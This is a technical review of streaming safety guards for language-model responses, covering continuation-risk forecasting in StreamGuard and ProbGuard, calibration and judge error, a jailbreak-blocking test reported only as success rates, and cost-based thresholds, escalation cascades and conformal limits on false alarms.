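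The formula also assumes that the guard picks the better label. A guard that checks only whether the text is already unsafe would label the announcement in the earlier table 0, although its risk is 0.80. If this label is used to predict how the response will end, its expected Brier score is 0.80, compared with 0.20 for a label of 1 and 0.16 for a prediction of 0.80. This guard's label isn't meant to predict the ending, so the extra error comes from using it for the wrong purpose.

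The Brier score can overstate how much a hard label loses for an operator with a single fixed threshold, who only needs to know which side of it a response's risk falls on. The lost information matters when the operator wants a different threshold, has to choose which responses to send to a reviewer first, or wants to combine the guard with another signal. If the hard labels reflect a threshold of 0.1, responses with risks of 0.11 and 0.95 get the same label.

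### Hard training labels and hard outputs

A guard can learn probabilities from hard labels. Suppose an assistant continues a certain kind of prefix 1,000 times and 300 of the responses are unsafe. A developer could label every prefix 0.3, or label 300 of them 1 and the other 700 0. Both sets of labels average 0.3. The Brier score and log loss are both lowest when the guard predicts the average label, so a guard that treats the prefixes alike would learn 0.3 in either case.

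This also answers part of the objection to copying the final verdict back to each prefix. If the response is a fresh sample from the deployed assistant, its verdict is one sample of how each prefix can turn out. "The" then gets the label 1 in some responses and 0 in many others. Each label looks absurd on its own, but the guard learns their average, which correctly reflects how often responses that begin this way turn out unsafe.

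Soft labels mainly reduce noise. At a true risk of 0.3, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.46 around that risk, compared with 0.11 for the average of 16 outcomes, the number Huang and colleagues sample per prefix. When prefixes are plentiful, drawing one continuation from each of 16 prefixes instead trains the guard on more situations with a similar number of generated responses. Repeated sampling is useful when suitable prompts are scarce, because it extracts more information from each one.

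Repeated sampling also avoids a problem with copying a response's label to every prefix. The 500 prefixes of a 500-token response all get their label from a single outcome, so an evaluator who counts them as 500 independent items will badly understate the sampling error. Sampling new continuations from each prefix gives separate outcomes.

Tao and colleagues found that one random vote per item works as well as all the votes, which supports using hard training labels. But they fitted only a single temperature to about 1,500 sentence pairs or 5,000 photographs, so the noise averaged out. A guard with billions of parameters can memorise individual outcomes and, as Guo and colleagues observed with image classifiers, keep reducing its training loss by becoming more confident. With a soft label of 0.3, the loss on that example is lowest when the guard predicts 0.3, and moving towards 0 or 1 increases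 it. Soft labels might therefore improve calibration in practice, even though hard labels would be enough with unlimited data.

A more serious problem is that the training responses may not come from the deployed assistant. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives a typical reason. Safety-trained models rarely write unsafe responses, so the team generated them with base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. These responses can teach a guard to recognise harmful finished text. But if a developer labelled each prefix with the verdict on the full response, the guard would learn the risk that a base model, rather than the deployed assistant, will continue that prefix into harmful text.

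A correction for the base rate may not fix this. Suppose the continuation risk after a neutral opening is 0.40 for the model that wrote the training data and 0.01 for the deployed assistant. After an announcement of dangerous instructions, the risks are 0.95 and 0.80. Subtracting 4.2 from the log-odds corrects the score for the opening, but it lowers the score for the announcement to 0.22, when it should be 0.80. The difference between the two models depends on the prefix, so one shift can't correct both scores.

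Soft labels have the same problem if the continuations come from other models. A label of 6/16 may be a precise estimate of how often the sampled model's continuations end unsafely, but still be far from the deployed assistant's risk. For calibration, one outcome from the deployed assistant can be more useful than many from another model.

If a guard returns only "safe" or "unsafe", the operator can't recover the risk for a particular response, however the developer trained the guard. Huang and colleagues describe Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma as guards that assign each text a discrete label. Many people do use such guards this way, but an operator with access to the label-token probabilities can keep those instead.

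### In defence of marking the first violation

A safety label should often record whether the text is already unsafe. An operator may need to know whether a user has seen dangerous instructions, or may have to show a reviewer which passage broke the policy. Such a label doesn't depend on which assistant would write the next sentence, so a developer can reuse it when the assistant changes. It also gives the operator a concrete reason for stopping a response, which a prediction about unwritten text doesn't.

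A guard that acts on forecasts will stop some harmless responses even when the forecasts are perfect. If it stops every response when its risk reaches 0.6, correct calibration means that about 40% of the stopped responses would have ended harmlessly. No improvement in the forecasts can avoid this at that point in the text. A guard that perfectly detects the first violation would stop none of those harmless responses, because it would wait until a response actually became unsafe. But it would also let the user read everything up to that point, which in a streaming product may include the start of the harmful passage.

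Real guards make mistakes under either approach, so the drawback of forecasting can be hard to see in test results. On harmless responses from XSTest, the largest forecasting guard that Kavumba and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 4.5%, compared with 4.6% for Qwen3Guard's largest streaming model in strict mode. Their middle-sized guard flagged 6.0%, compared with 4.9% for the nearest Qwen3Guard model. These tests also can't distinguish a bad forecast from a good one that happened not to come true. If a response had a 0.8 risk of becoming unsafe at its halfway point but the assistant then backed out, stopping it there counts as a false alarm, even though most responses with that prefix would have been unsafe.

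## Estimating the risk of an unfinished response by sampling continuations

To train or test a guard that forecasts how a response will end, a developer needs a reference value for the continuation risk of each prefix. The developer can estimate this value by having a language model finish the prefix several times and counting how many of the results are unsafe. Two teams built guards this way in 2026. Kavumba and colleagues published StreamGuard in April, and Huang and colleagues published ProbGuard in August. Of the two teams, only Huang and colleagues measured calibration.

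### The procedure

1. Take a prompt and the first k tokens of a response to it.
2. Have a language model write N endings (continuations) at random, each starting from the same prefix.
3. Have a judge label each completed response 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe.
4. Average the labels. If 6 of 16 responses are unsafe, the target for this prefix is 0.375.
5. Repeat this for many prefixes, and train a guard to predict the target from the prompt and the prefix.

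Sampling continuations during live use would be far too slow. Huang and colleagues sample 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens each, or up to 8,192 extra tokens per prefix. A trained guard makes only one prediction instead. The largest version of StreamGuard takes 9.5 milliseconds to do this, about as long as the assistant Llama 3 8B takes to write one token.

Both teams train with log loss on these soft labels, so a guard can learn calibrated probabilities. But each is the probability that a particular judge will label a particular model's continuation "unsafe". If the soft labels are systematically wrong, the guard learns the same error.

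### How many continuations are enough

If the true risk is c and the N continuations are independent, the target has a standard error of

√(c(1 − c)/N).

| True risk | Standard error with 16 continuations | Chance that none of the 16 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 19% |
| 0.02 | 0.035 | 72% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 99.8% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations. Huang and colleagues compared several sample sizes, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and ten-token prefixes written by Qwen3-8B, an open model that was one of their assistants. They measured how far the averages of smaller samples were from the average of 128 continuations, which they used as the reference.

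| Continuations | Root-mean-square difference from the reference | Safe/unsafe decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.101 | 5.6% |
| 16 | 0.071 | 3.6% |
| 32 | 0.046 | 2.8% |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.8% |

They settled on 16 continuations. The true error is probably slightly larger than the error in the table, because the smaller samples seem to have been drawn from the same 128 continuations. On that assumption, all four differences fit the formula above if c(1 − c) averages about 0.09 across the prefixes. A target based on 16 continuations then has a sampling variance of 0.09/16, or about 0.0056. Even a guard that predicted the true risk of every prefix exactly would have a mean squared error of about 0.0056 against these targets.

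The table shows how stable the targets are, but it doesn't show how well a guard trained on them performs. A guard learns from thousands of prefixes, so random errors in the targets largely average out. Neither team tested whether training on 16 continuations per prefix produces a better guard than training on one continuation from each of 16 times as many prefixes.

Averaging doesn't help if the training data contain no unsafe continuations. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that a well-trained assistant may produce an unsafe output only once in a million attempts. Ten attempts per prompt will almost never include one, so a classifier fitted to the results can miss the risk completely.

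*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes importance sampling for when harmful responses are rare. The method alters the assistant's internal activations to create a version that gives harmful responses more often, then samples from that version. Each response is weighted by how likely the original assistant was to write it, relative to the altered version. A harmful response that the original was a hundred times less likely to write counts as one hundredth of a response.

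Weighted sampling can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With the same number of samples, ordinary sampling would have a 95% chance of missing an event this rare, and it would need about 111,000 samples to reduce the standard error to 30% of the true probability. The weighted method estimates the risk of a whole prompt, but the same weighting should work for the continuations of a prefix.

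An operator who blocks at a risk of 0.1 doesn't need to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million. The difference matters for estimating total harm, since a million responses would contain about 100 unsafe ones at the higher risk and about one at the lower.

### Errors from the judge

Huang and colleagues trained their own judge, CalibEval, because they considered commercial moderation services too slow and expensive for labelling so many continuations. Its model card, *CalibEval* on Hugging Face (a site for sharing models), describes a classifier based on RoBERTa-large, which is very small by current standards. By default, the evaluation scripts apply a threshold of 0.5 to its unsafe probability to reach a verdict. The table compares CalibEval with three large language models on PKU responses, using the dataset's own labels as the truth.

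| Judge | Unsafe responses labelled unsafe | Safe responses labelled unsafe | Time for 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalibEval | 94.4% | 5.8% | 4.9 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 49.0% | 2,321 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 41.4% | 2,148 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 39.2% | 6,009 seconds |

At CalibEval's error rates, a true risk of c produces an average target of

0.944c + 0.058(1 − c) = 0.058 + 0.886c.

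A risk of 0 becomes 0.058, 0.1 becomes 0.147, and 1 becomes 0.944, while 0.5 barely changes, to 0.501. Sampling more continuations won't correct this. If 1% of an assistant's responses are unsafe, the targets average 6.7%, so a guard that matches them perfectly overstates the total risk almost sevenfold.

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula by subtracting 0.058 from the target and dividing by 0.886. This correction works on average but may not work for a particular prefix. Continuations of the same prefix tend to resemble each other, so the judge may make the same mistake on all of them. If it misclassifies advice on preventing an overdose as instructions for causing one, 16 harmless continuations could give a target of 1.

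The other three judges labelled as unsafe between 39% and 49% of the responses that PKU's labellers had marked safe. These judges are much more capable models than CalibEval, so they may be applying a stricter standard than PKU's labellers did. With GPT-5 as the judge, a prefix with no risk by PKU's standard would get an average target of 0.414. The choice of judge can therefore matter far more than the number of continuations.

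### Whose continuations, and how they are sampled

Huang and colleagues have the assistant that wrote a prefix continue it. Kavumba and colleagues instead use a pool of four models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B), each of which writes four continuations. If the models produce 4, 2, 1 and 1 unsafe continuations, the target is 8/16, or 0.5, although the estimates for individual models range from 0.25 to 1. Pooling makes the target depend less on one model's behavior, but the result may not match the risk of any assistant that an operator runs.

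In the team's ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, the guard's performance depended on which model wrote the continuations. With only Llama 3 8B, the guard stopped 93.8% of unsafe responses by the end of the first unsafe sentence, compared with 85.9% with only Qwen2.5 7B. A likely reason is that Llama continued more of the training prefixes into harmful text, which raised the targets.

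The sampling temperature also changes the risk. Suppose an assistant at temperature 1 begins its reply with "Sure" 20% of the time and "Sorry" 80% of the time, and only the replies that begin with "Sure" are unsafe. If all of those are unsafe, the risk is 0.20. At a temperature of 0.7, "Sorry" becomes more likely and the risk falls to 0.12. If the assistant always picks the most probable token, the risk is 0. Huang and colleagues sample at 1.0 and Kavumba and colleagues at 0.7, so their targets would differ even with the same model and judge.

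A length limit introduces another error, because the judge evaluates only what the model wrote before the limit. With ProbGuard's limit of 512 tokens, a response that first becomes harmful at token 600 counts as safe. This shouldn't affect short answers much, but it could lower the targets for long reports or stories.

### StreamGuard

Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on prompts and responses from four public safety datasets. They sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts, reasoning that all the unsafe responses in these datasets follow unsafe prompts. They used Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode to judge the continuations. For a complete response, the training target is the dataset's label. StreamGuard is a fine-tuned language model with a small added layer that gives a risk score after every token.

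The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard with its main competitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B in strict mode, which predicts whether the text is already unsafe.

| | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1, prompts | 88.2 | 86.7 |
| Average F1, responses checked token by token | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| F1, timing test | 97.5 | 95.9 |
| Stopped on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
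| Stopped late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |

The last four rows come from a test set of 813 unsafe responses in which annotators marked the first unsafe sentence. A stop is on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. StreamGuard missed about 40 of the responses, and its competitor missed about 64.

The timing test alone can't show whether a guard forecasts well, because a guard that stopped every response at its first token would always be on time. Ruling this out also requires a low false alarm rate, and at this size the two guards wrongly flagged almost the same share of harmless XSTest responses. A guard also has little room to stop early, because in 91% of the examples the first sentence of the response is already unsafe.

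The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of forecasting, because the guards have different base models and training data. According to *SingProbe Technical Report*, Qwen3Guard-Stream's training labels also came from sampled continuations. Its developers turned the share of unsafe continuations into a hard boundary, while StreamGuard keeps the average.

An ablation compares the mean of the 16 judgments with their median and maximum. Only the mean estimates the continuation risk. If the judge returns mostly 0 or 1, the median is close to a hard label based on the majority of continuations. The maximum is 1 if any continuation is unsafe, which happens 81% of the time when the true risk is 0.1.

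| Target | Average F1, responses | Stopped on time | Missed | False alarms, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81.9 | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Median | 81.2 | 90.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Maximum | 79.0 | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Minimum | 80.9 | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

The mean gives the best balance, but the median, which replaces probabilities with something close to hard labels, is less than one F1 point behind. A small difference is expected because F1 depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. The maximum and minimum mostly make the guard stricter or more lenient.

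Sampling at every token isn't necessary either. Some versions used targets only for the first token and every eighth token after it, and the average F1 on responses stayed at 81.9. For a 500-token response, this reduces the number of continuations from 8,000 to about 1,000. Using more continuations from fewer models didn't help, as 32 from two models gave an average F1 of 81.1.

The targets are attached to pieces of text rather than to one model's tokens, so Kavumba and colleagues could reuse them for guards that split text differently. Using targets built for Llama 3, a 1-billion-parameter guard based on Gemma 3 reached an F1 of 81.3 on responses, compared with 80.2 for the Llama guard of the same size.

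None of these results measures calibration. The paper reports no Brier score or ECE, and it uses "benign calibration" to mean the false-alarm rate. Log loss rewards calibrated scores for StreamGuard's own pool of models and its own judge, but the paper doesn't test whether 70% of continuations are unsafe when StreamGuard gives a score of 0.7.

### ProbGuard

ProbGuard takes the assistant's token probabilities as input instead of its text. At each step, Huang and colleagues keep the 50 most probable tokens, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, convert each token to text, and look up the vectors for that text in ProbGuard's own vocabulary. The average of these vectors, weighted by the rescaled probabilities, is the input for that step.

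For example, if the assistant gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.3, and only these candidates are kept, ProbGuard's input is two thirds of the vector for "Sure" plus one third of the vector for "Sorry". A guard given only the text would receive "Sure", with no indication that the assistant might have refused. ProbGuard needs the assistant's token probabilities but not its hidden states, so it can work with assistants of different designs.

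The researchers trained it on 3,000 harmful prompts from PKU, WildGuard and SEval, using prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens. They tested it with three assistants on 1,000 new prompts from each dataset and compared it with 13 baselines, including ordinary guards, streaming guards, classifiers that read hidden states, and two methods that ask a model for its confidence.

The next table gives the results after ten tokens. "Brier" here is the mean squared difference from the sampled targets. The best baseline is whichever of the 13 had the lowest value for that row and column, so it can differ between entries.

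| Assistant and prompts | Brier, ProbGuard | Brier, best baseline | ECE, ProbGuard | ECE, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, PKU | 0.0141 | 0.1151 | 0.0249 | 0.0979 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 0.0215 | 0.1172 | 0.0259 | 0.0999 |
| Qwen3-8B, SEval | 0.0563 | 0.2112 | 0.0539 | 0.1187 |
| Llama 3 8B, PKU | 0.0227 | 0.0881 | 0.0275 | 0.1075 |
| Llama 3 8B, WildGuard | 0.0328 | 0.0838 | 0.0466 | 0.1238 |
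| Llama 3 8B, SEval | 0.0690 | 0.1338 | 0.0989 | 0.0942 |
| Gemma 2 9B, PKU | 0.0043 | 0.0101 | 0.0070 | 0.0088 |
| Gemma 2 9B, WildGuard | 0.0117 | 0.0391 | 0.0130 | 0.0290 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SEval | 0.0272 | 0.0697 | 0.0347 | 0.0600 |

ProbGuard has the lowest Brier score in all nine settings. According to the abstract, it also has the best calibration in all nine, but on Llama 3 with SEval prompts a baseline called ShieldHead has a slightly lower ECE (0.0942 against 0.0989). ShieldHead's Brier score there is almost twice ProbGuard's, so ProbGuard's forecasts are still clearly better.

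The abstract also reports a 79.6% average reduction in the Brier score. That figure compares ProbGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, the baseline with the best average. The reduction is 70% against the best baseline in each row.

### What the low Brier scores mean

On Qwen3-8B and PKU, ProbGuard's Brier score is one eighth of the best baseline's. The ratio is this large in large part because forecasts are scored against averages instead of single outcomes. The sampling test gives an estimated average of 0.09 for c(1 − c), so noise in the targets adds about 0.0056 to each score. With one outcome per prefix, the noise would add 0.09, and the scores would be about 0.10 and 0.20, a ratio of only two, although ProbGuard's forecasts would be just as accurate.

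The paper doesn't include a constant forecast of the average risk, which would be the natural reference, but one of its experiments allows a rough estimate of how that forecast would score. A version of the guard that reads hidden states had an ECE of only 0.029 but a Brier score of 0.0886. A nearly calibrated predictor seldom scores much worse than the constant forecast, so the constant forecast would probably have scored about 0.09 or more. ProbGuard's Brier score of 0.0141 is much better, but the best baseline's 0.1151 may be no better than giving every prefix the same score.

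The baselines did so badly partly because most of them look for existing violations rather than predict later ones. After ten tokens, hardly any response contains dangerous content, so these guards should give nearly all of them a low risk score. Llama Guard 3 had an average Brier score of 0.098 in *Safety Reconstructed*, on finished texts and prompts with ordinary labels. On ProbGuard's ten-token prefixes, its Brier scores range from 0.223 to 0.401, while always predicting 0.5 would give at most 0.25.

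Llama Guard 3's errors can't all come from giving low scores until the harm is explicit, because a guard that did this would give few high scores. Llama Guard 3 scored even blank responses to harmful prompts as probably unsafe, which suggests another cause. If it does the same with short prefixes, its scores depend mostly on the prompt and will overstate the risk whenever the assistant goes on to refuse.

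A fairer test would first correct the baselines' scores using some of the same sampled targets. Even Platt scaling, which fits only two parameters, could turn a score for how harmful the prompt is into a more realistic estimate of how often the assistant complies. Huang and colleagues report no such comparison, so ProbGuard may lead partly because it was the only method that had learned how often these assistants give unsafe answers.

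### The target matters more than the input

Huang and colleagues also trained, on the same targets, a version that takes the tokens of the prefix as input instead of their probabilities. The table compares the two versions on PKU prompts.

| Assistant | Brier, tokens only | Brier, probabilities | ECE, tokens only | ECE, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0159 | 0.0141 | 0.0179 | 0.0249 |
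| Llama 3 8B | 0.0286 | 0.0227 | 0.0409 | 0.0275 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0055 | 0.0043 | 0.0058 | 0.0070 |

Using probabilities as input lowers the Brier score by 11% to 22%, but the tokens-only version has the lower ECE for two of the three assistants. On Qwen3-8B, the tokens-only version achieves 98% of the improvement over the best baseline. Most of the gain must therefore come from training on sampled risks, with prompts like those in the test, rather than from adding probabilities.

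One reason to expect this is that an assistant chooses its next token based on the prompt and the tokens it has already written. Once it has written "Sure", the rest of the response doesn't depend on whether that word had a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. The earlier probabilities can still help a guard with little information about the assistant, because a near-refusal shows that this assistant is inclined to refuse. That could explain why they help most consistently with the Brier score, but never by much.

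For an operator, this is good news. Many commercial interfaces hide token probabilities, and a guard that reads only text would lose little accuracy.

It is less clear how much the first tokens of a response improve the prediction. When Huang and colleagues gave the largest ProbGuard 20 tokens instead of 5, its Brier score fell only from 0.0174 to 0.0157. They didn't test a predictor that uses only the prompt. If one did almost as well, an operator could estimate the risk before the assistant wrote anything.

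The example code on the Hugging Face page for *ProbGuard-0.6b* generates each prefix by always taking the assistant's most probable token. Each prompt then has only one prefix, so its risk depends on the prompt alone. If the evaluation used the same rule, it didn't test the guard on less likely prefixes and could miss the value of reading prefixes at all. A guard should be most useful on the less likely ones, because an assistant that refuses 95% of the time may be dangerous only in the other 5%.

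### A reference that comes from the same judge

CalibEval labelled the continuations for both training and testing. ProbGuard could therefore learn CalibEval's mistakes and score better by repeating them, while the baselines were not trained on its labels. If the mistakes were spread evenly, this would hardly matter, because a forecast equal to the true risk would differ from the target computed from its labels by at most 0.058, which adds no more than 0.0034 to the Brier score.

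Errors that depend on the topic could have a larger effect, and so could a difference between the baseline's and the judge's definitions of unsafe. A baseline built on a strict policy might correctly predict that a response will break that policy and still score poorly against a lenient judge. The simplest check would be to have people label several hundred of the sampled continuations, then recompute the targets and scores.

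Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard only on harmful prompts and measured its calibration on prompts from safety datasets. The paper has no test on ordinary traffic, where the average risk would be far lower and an error of a few percentage points could be larger than the risk itself.

### Blocking attacks

In a separate test, Huang and colleagues used six jailbreak methods to attack Qwen3-8B with 200 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded about 46% of the time. ProbGuard checked the first ten tokens and reduced this to under 1%. Its smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, let through just under 3%.

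Llama Guard 3 let through about 2.4% of the attacks, the lowest share of any baseline, even though its Brier scores were among the worst. This is possible because every request in the attack test is harmful, so a guard that flags every reply to a harmful request will stop nearly all the attacks, however badly it estimates the assistant's chance of complying. Qwen3Guard-Stream had the best average Brier score among the baselines but let through more than 9% of the attacks.

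The paper doesn't report how often harmless responses were stopped. Its attack results alone can't show whether ProbGuard separates attacks from ordinary requests, because a guard that stopped every response would let no attacks through. Each method used the threshold with the best F1 score on a separate part of PKU. This makes an extremely strict threshold less likely, but it doesn't replace a test on harmless prompts. *FreoStream*, by comparison, measures both successful attacks and wrongful refusals.

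GPT-5 judged whether the attacks had succeeded. In the comparison of judges, it had labelled 41% of PKU's safe responses as unsafe, so the attack test probably used a stricter definition of harm than ProbGuard's training targets. This may raise the success rates of all the attacks, but it shouldn't favour ProbGuard.

### Replications and later work

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of either guard. ProbGuard would be easier to check because its Hugging Face page links to the code, the calibration data and three versions of the model. The page warns that results depend on the assistant, how it picks tokens, the prefix length and the threshold, and that most of the evaluation was in English. For high-risk uses, the page recommends checking the finished response as well.

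Most later work on streaming guards takes other approaches. *SentGuard* trains on sentence-level prefixes with annotated evidence of harm instead of sampled risks. *ADTGuard* (2026), which reads the assistant's internal states, compares guards by F1. Neither *ADTGuard* nor *PGuard* lists StreamGuard or ProbGuard among its baselines, so no common test shows whether forecasting guards are better than the newest alternatives.

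*SingProbe Technical Report* describes an alternative to sampling and judging continuations for every prefix, which researchers at Ant Group consider too computationally demanding. They train a small probe using only the label of the complete response. During training, they give more weight to tokens that the probe already scores as risky. Harmless openings in unsafe responses therefore have little influence, while similar openings in safe responses lower the probe's risk score for such text.

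This weighting helps the probe find where harmful text begins. On three test sets, the chance that a random unsafe token scored above a random safe one averaged 0.948, compared with 0.923 when all tokens counted equally. But the weighting should make early prefixes score below their true continuation risk, because unsafe endings count for less than safe ones.

To get forecasts from such a probe, an operator would have to check its scores against sampled continuations. If prefixes with higher scores lead to unsafe responses more often, the operator could use the same samples to convert the scores into calibrated risk estimates.

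## Turning a probability into a decision to stop, pass or escalate

An operator can use a guard model's score to stop a response, let it pass, or send it to a person or a larger model. The best choice depends on the probability that the response is unsafe and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### A threshold from costs

Let F be the cost of stopping a harmless response, and L the cost of letting an unsafe one through. If p is the unsafe probability, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and passing has an expected cost of pL. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

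p > F / (F + L).

If missing a harmful item is 20 times as bad as wrongly stopping a harmless one, the threshold for stopping is 1/21, or about 0.048. Only the ratio matters, so the operator doesn't have to put a number on each mistake separately. The ratio can differ between kinds of harm. If a missed weapons recipe is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong stop, the threshold for that category is about 0.001, and checking whether scores that low are accurate would take thousands of labelled items.

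The rule works only if the score is a calibrated probability. Suppose an overconfident guard reports log-odds three times their true value. A response with a true risk of 0.20 then scores 0.015 and passes, with an expected loss of 4F, compared with 0.8F for stopping it. A threshold of 0.048 on the raw score corresponds to a true risk of 0.27, so the operator is acting as if a missed harm were 2.7 times as bad as a wrong stop instead of 20 times.

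A changed base rate can cause the opposite error, because scores calibrated on a balanced test set overstate the risk in ordinary traffic.

The same costs can help an operator choose between guards. Hu calculates the expected cost per item as

(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is the share of items that are harmful and λ is L/F. When 1% of items are harmful, OLMo-2-7B is the cheapest of his six general-purpose models at cost ratios of 1, 5 and 10, because it raises few false alarms. Its costs are 0.102, 0.124 and 0.151. But letting everything through would cost only πλ, which is 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, so at that base rate the best model is worse than none. Some of Hu's harmless items are there because they look harmful, so false alarms should be less common in ordinary traffic. Even so, any such comparison should include the option of not using a guard.

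### When to ask for a second opinion

Escalation adds a third option with its own cost, E. If the reviewer is always right, escalating is worthwhile when E is lower than the expected cost of both stopping and passing, which means

E/L < p < 1 − E/F.

With L = 20F and E = 0.2F, the operator should escalate every response with an unsafe probability between 0.01 and 0.8, a range far from symmetrical around 0.5. A response with a probability of 0.03 should go to a reviewer, because passing it has an expected loss of 0.6F, which is more than E. A response with a probability of 0.85 should be stopped without review, because stopping it has an expected loss of only 0.15F, which is less than E. The guard's top-label confidence is 0.97 for the first response and 0.85 for the second, so a rule that escalates the least confident verdicts would wrongly escalate the second before the first.

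Most published tests still escalate the items the classifier is least confident about, and count false positives and false negatives equally. They usually measure selective risk, which is the error rate on the items that remain automated. Hu sent each model's least confident items to a hypothetical reviewer and measured the error rate on the rest. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Model | Error rate, all automated | Most confident 80% | Most confident 50% | Share of all errors in the reviewed half |
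|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.073 | 0.044 | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.126 | 0.084 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.137 | 0.084 | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.120 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.290 | 0.247 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.433 | 0.332 | 64% |

Reviewing a random half of the cases would catch 50% of the errors and leave the error rate among the rest unchanged. For Gemma-2-9B, using confidence to choose which half to review cuts that rate from 0.173 to 0.084. For OLMo-2-7B, it stays at 0.247 despite the model's low ECE, because many of the model's mistakes have high confidence. Temperature scaling wouldn't change these results.

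A separate quota for each kind of content might help. When Hu selected the least confident half within each benchmark, OLMo-2-7B's error rate fell to 0.193 and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.332 to 0.299, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 0.084 to 0.097.

These error rates are estimates, and an operator may want an upper limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a method that adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of accepted items and δ is the allowed chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit. The method starts with the strictest confidence threshold and relaxes it until the limit exceeds the target. For the half of the items on which Gemma-2-9B is most confident, about 700, the margin at δ = 0.05 is 0.051, so the upper limit is 0.135.

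Calibration makes it easier to predict how many items a confidence threshold will send to reviewers. Pham and colleagues tuned a threshold for their guard, UniGuard, on its development data, requiring it to decide at least 80% of items itself. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, the version trained with their calibration objective still decided about three quarters of the items. Without that objective, the guard decided only about two fifths and deferred the rest, so reviewers would have had roughly three times the planned workload.

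### Deferring to a larger guard

A larger guard model is usually more practical than a person for reviewing doubtful items, especially while a user is waiting. In a cascade, a small guard checks everything and passes only the doubtful items to a larger one. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a study from ICML 2026, tested this approach with 18 guards from four model families on 10 benchmarks. Correction reduced the guards' ECE from between 6% and 28% to below 2.5% in most cases. A cascade from a 2-billion- to an 8-billion-parameter guard came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy at 55% lower cost.

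If compute is proportional to model size, running the small guard on every item takes 25% of the compute that the larger guard would need. The total of 45% leaves 20%, which is enough to send about one item in five to the larger guard.

It is less clear how much of the saving comes from calibration. Temperature scaling doesn't change which fifth of the items the guard is least certain about, so an operator who defers a fixed share would get the same result without it. Platt scaling can change which items are deferred, because its shift moves the score at which the guard is least certain. Calibration is also useful when the operator sets the threshold in advance, as in Pham and colleagues' test.

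A small guard's uncertainty is an imperfect reason to defer to a larger one, because the larger guard may be wrong about the same items. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network, the router, to predict when the small guard is wrong and the large one is right. The router takes the small guard's final hidden state as input, so it adds little computation. With the 1- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3, a perfect router would use the larger guard's verdict on only 5.09% of the WildGuardMix test items and reach an F1 score of 0.810. This is much better than either guard alone, because each guard is right about some items that the other gets wrong.

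The real router is well short of perfect. The table shows its results on WildGuardMix responses, with running time given relative to using the small guard alone.

| Method | F1 | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard only | 0.664 | 1.0 |
| Large guard only | 0.705 | 4.4 |
| Defer if confidence is below 0.89 | 0.715 | 2.2 |
| The same rule after temperature scaling | 0.707 | 5.0 |
| SafeRoute | 0.734 | 1.9 |

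Lee and colleagues defer an item to the large guard when the small guard's entropy is above 0.5, which is the same as a confidence below about 0.89. They kept this cut-off after temperature scaling, which lowered the small guard's confidence. Far more items then fell below 0.89, and the cascade became slower than the large guard alone. A lower confidence cut-off would have reproduced the result of the unscaled scores exactly. The slowdown is therefore evidence that the threshold has to change with the scores, and it doesn't show that calibration is harmful.

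SafeRoute was faster than the unscaled rule on all six test sets and had a higher F1 score on four. It did worse on OpenAI's moderation data, where it was also less accurate than simple uncertainty at identifying which items to escalate. The router was trained on WildGuardMix, so it may have done worse because the data was unfamiliar. An operator would also have to retrain the router after replacing either guard.

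### Limiting false alarms without calibrated probabilities

Sometimes an operator just wants to stop no more than 1% of harmless responses. This doesn't require calibrated probabilities, only scores for a sample of responses known to be harmless. A conformal threshold uses the ranks of those scores. For a new item with score s, *ConformalGuard* calculates

p-value = (1 + number of harmless calibration items scoring at least s) / (n + 1),

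where n is the number of calibration items. The p-value is not the probability that the item is harmless. It measures how unusual the score would be for a harmless item.

With 999 harmless calibration items and a 1% limit on false alarms, the guard flags a new item if at most nine of them score at least as high. A harmless new item is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and only the top ten lead to a flag, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however badly calibrated the scores are. With fewer than 99 calibration items, the smallest possible p-value is above 0.01, so the guard would flag nothing.

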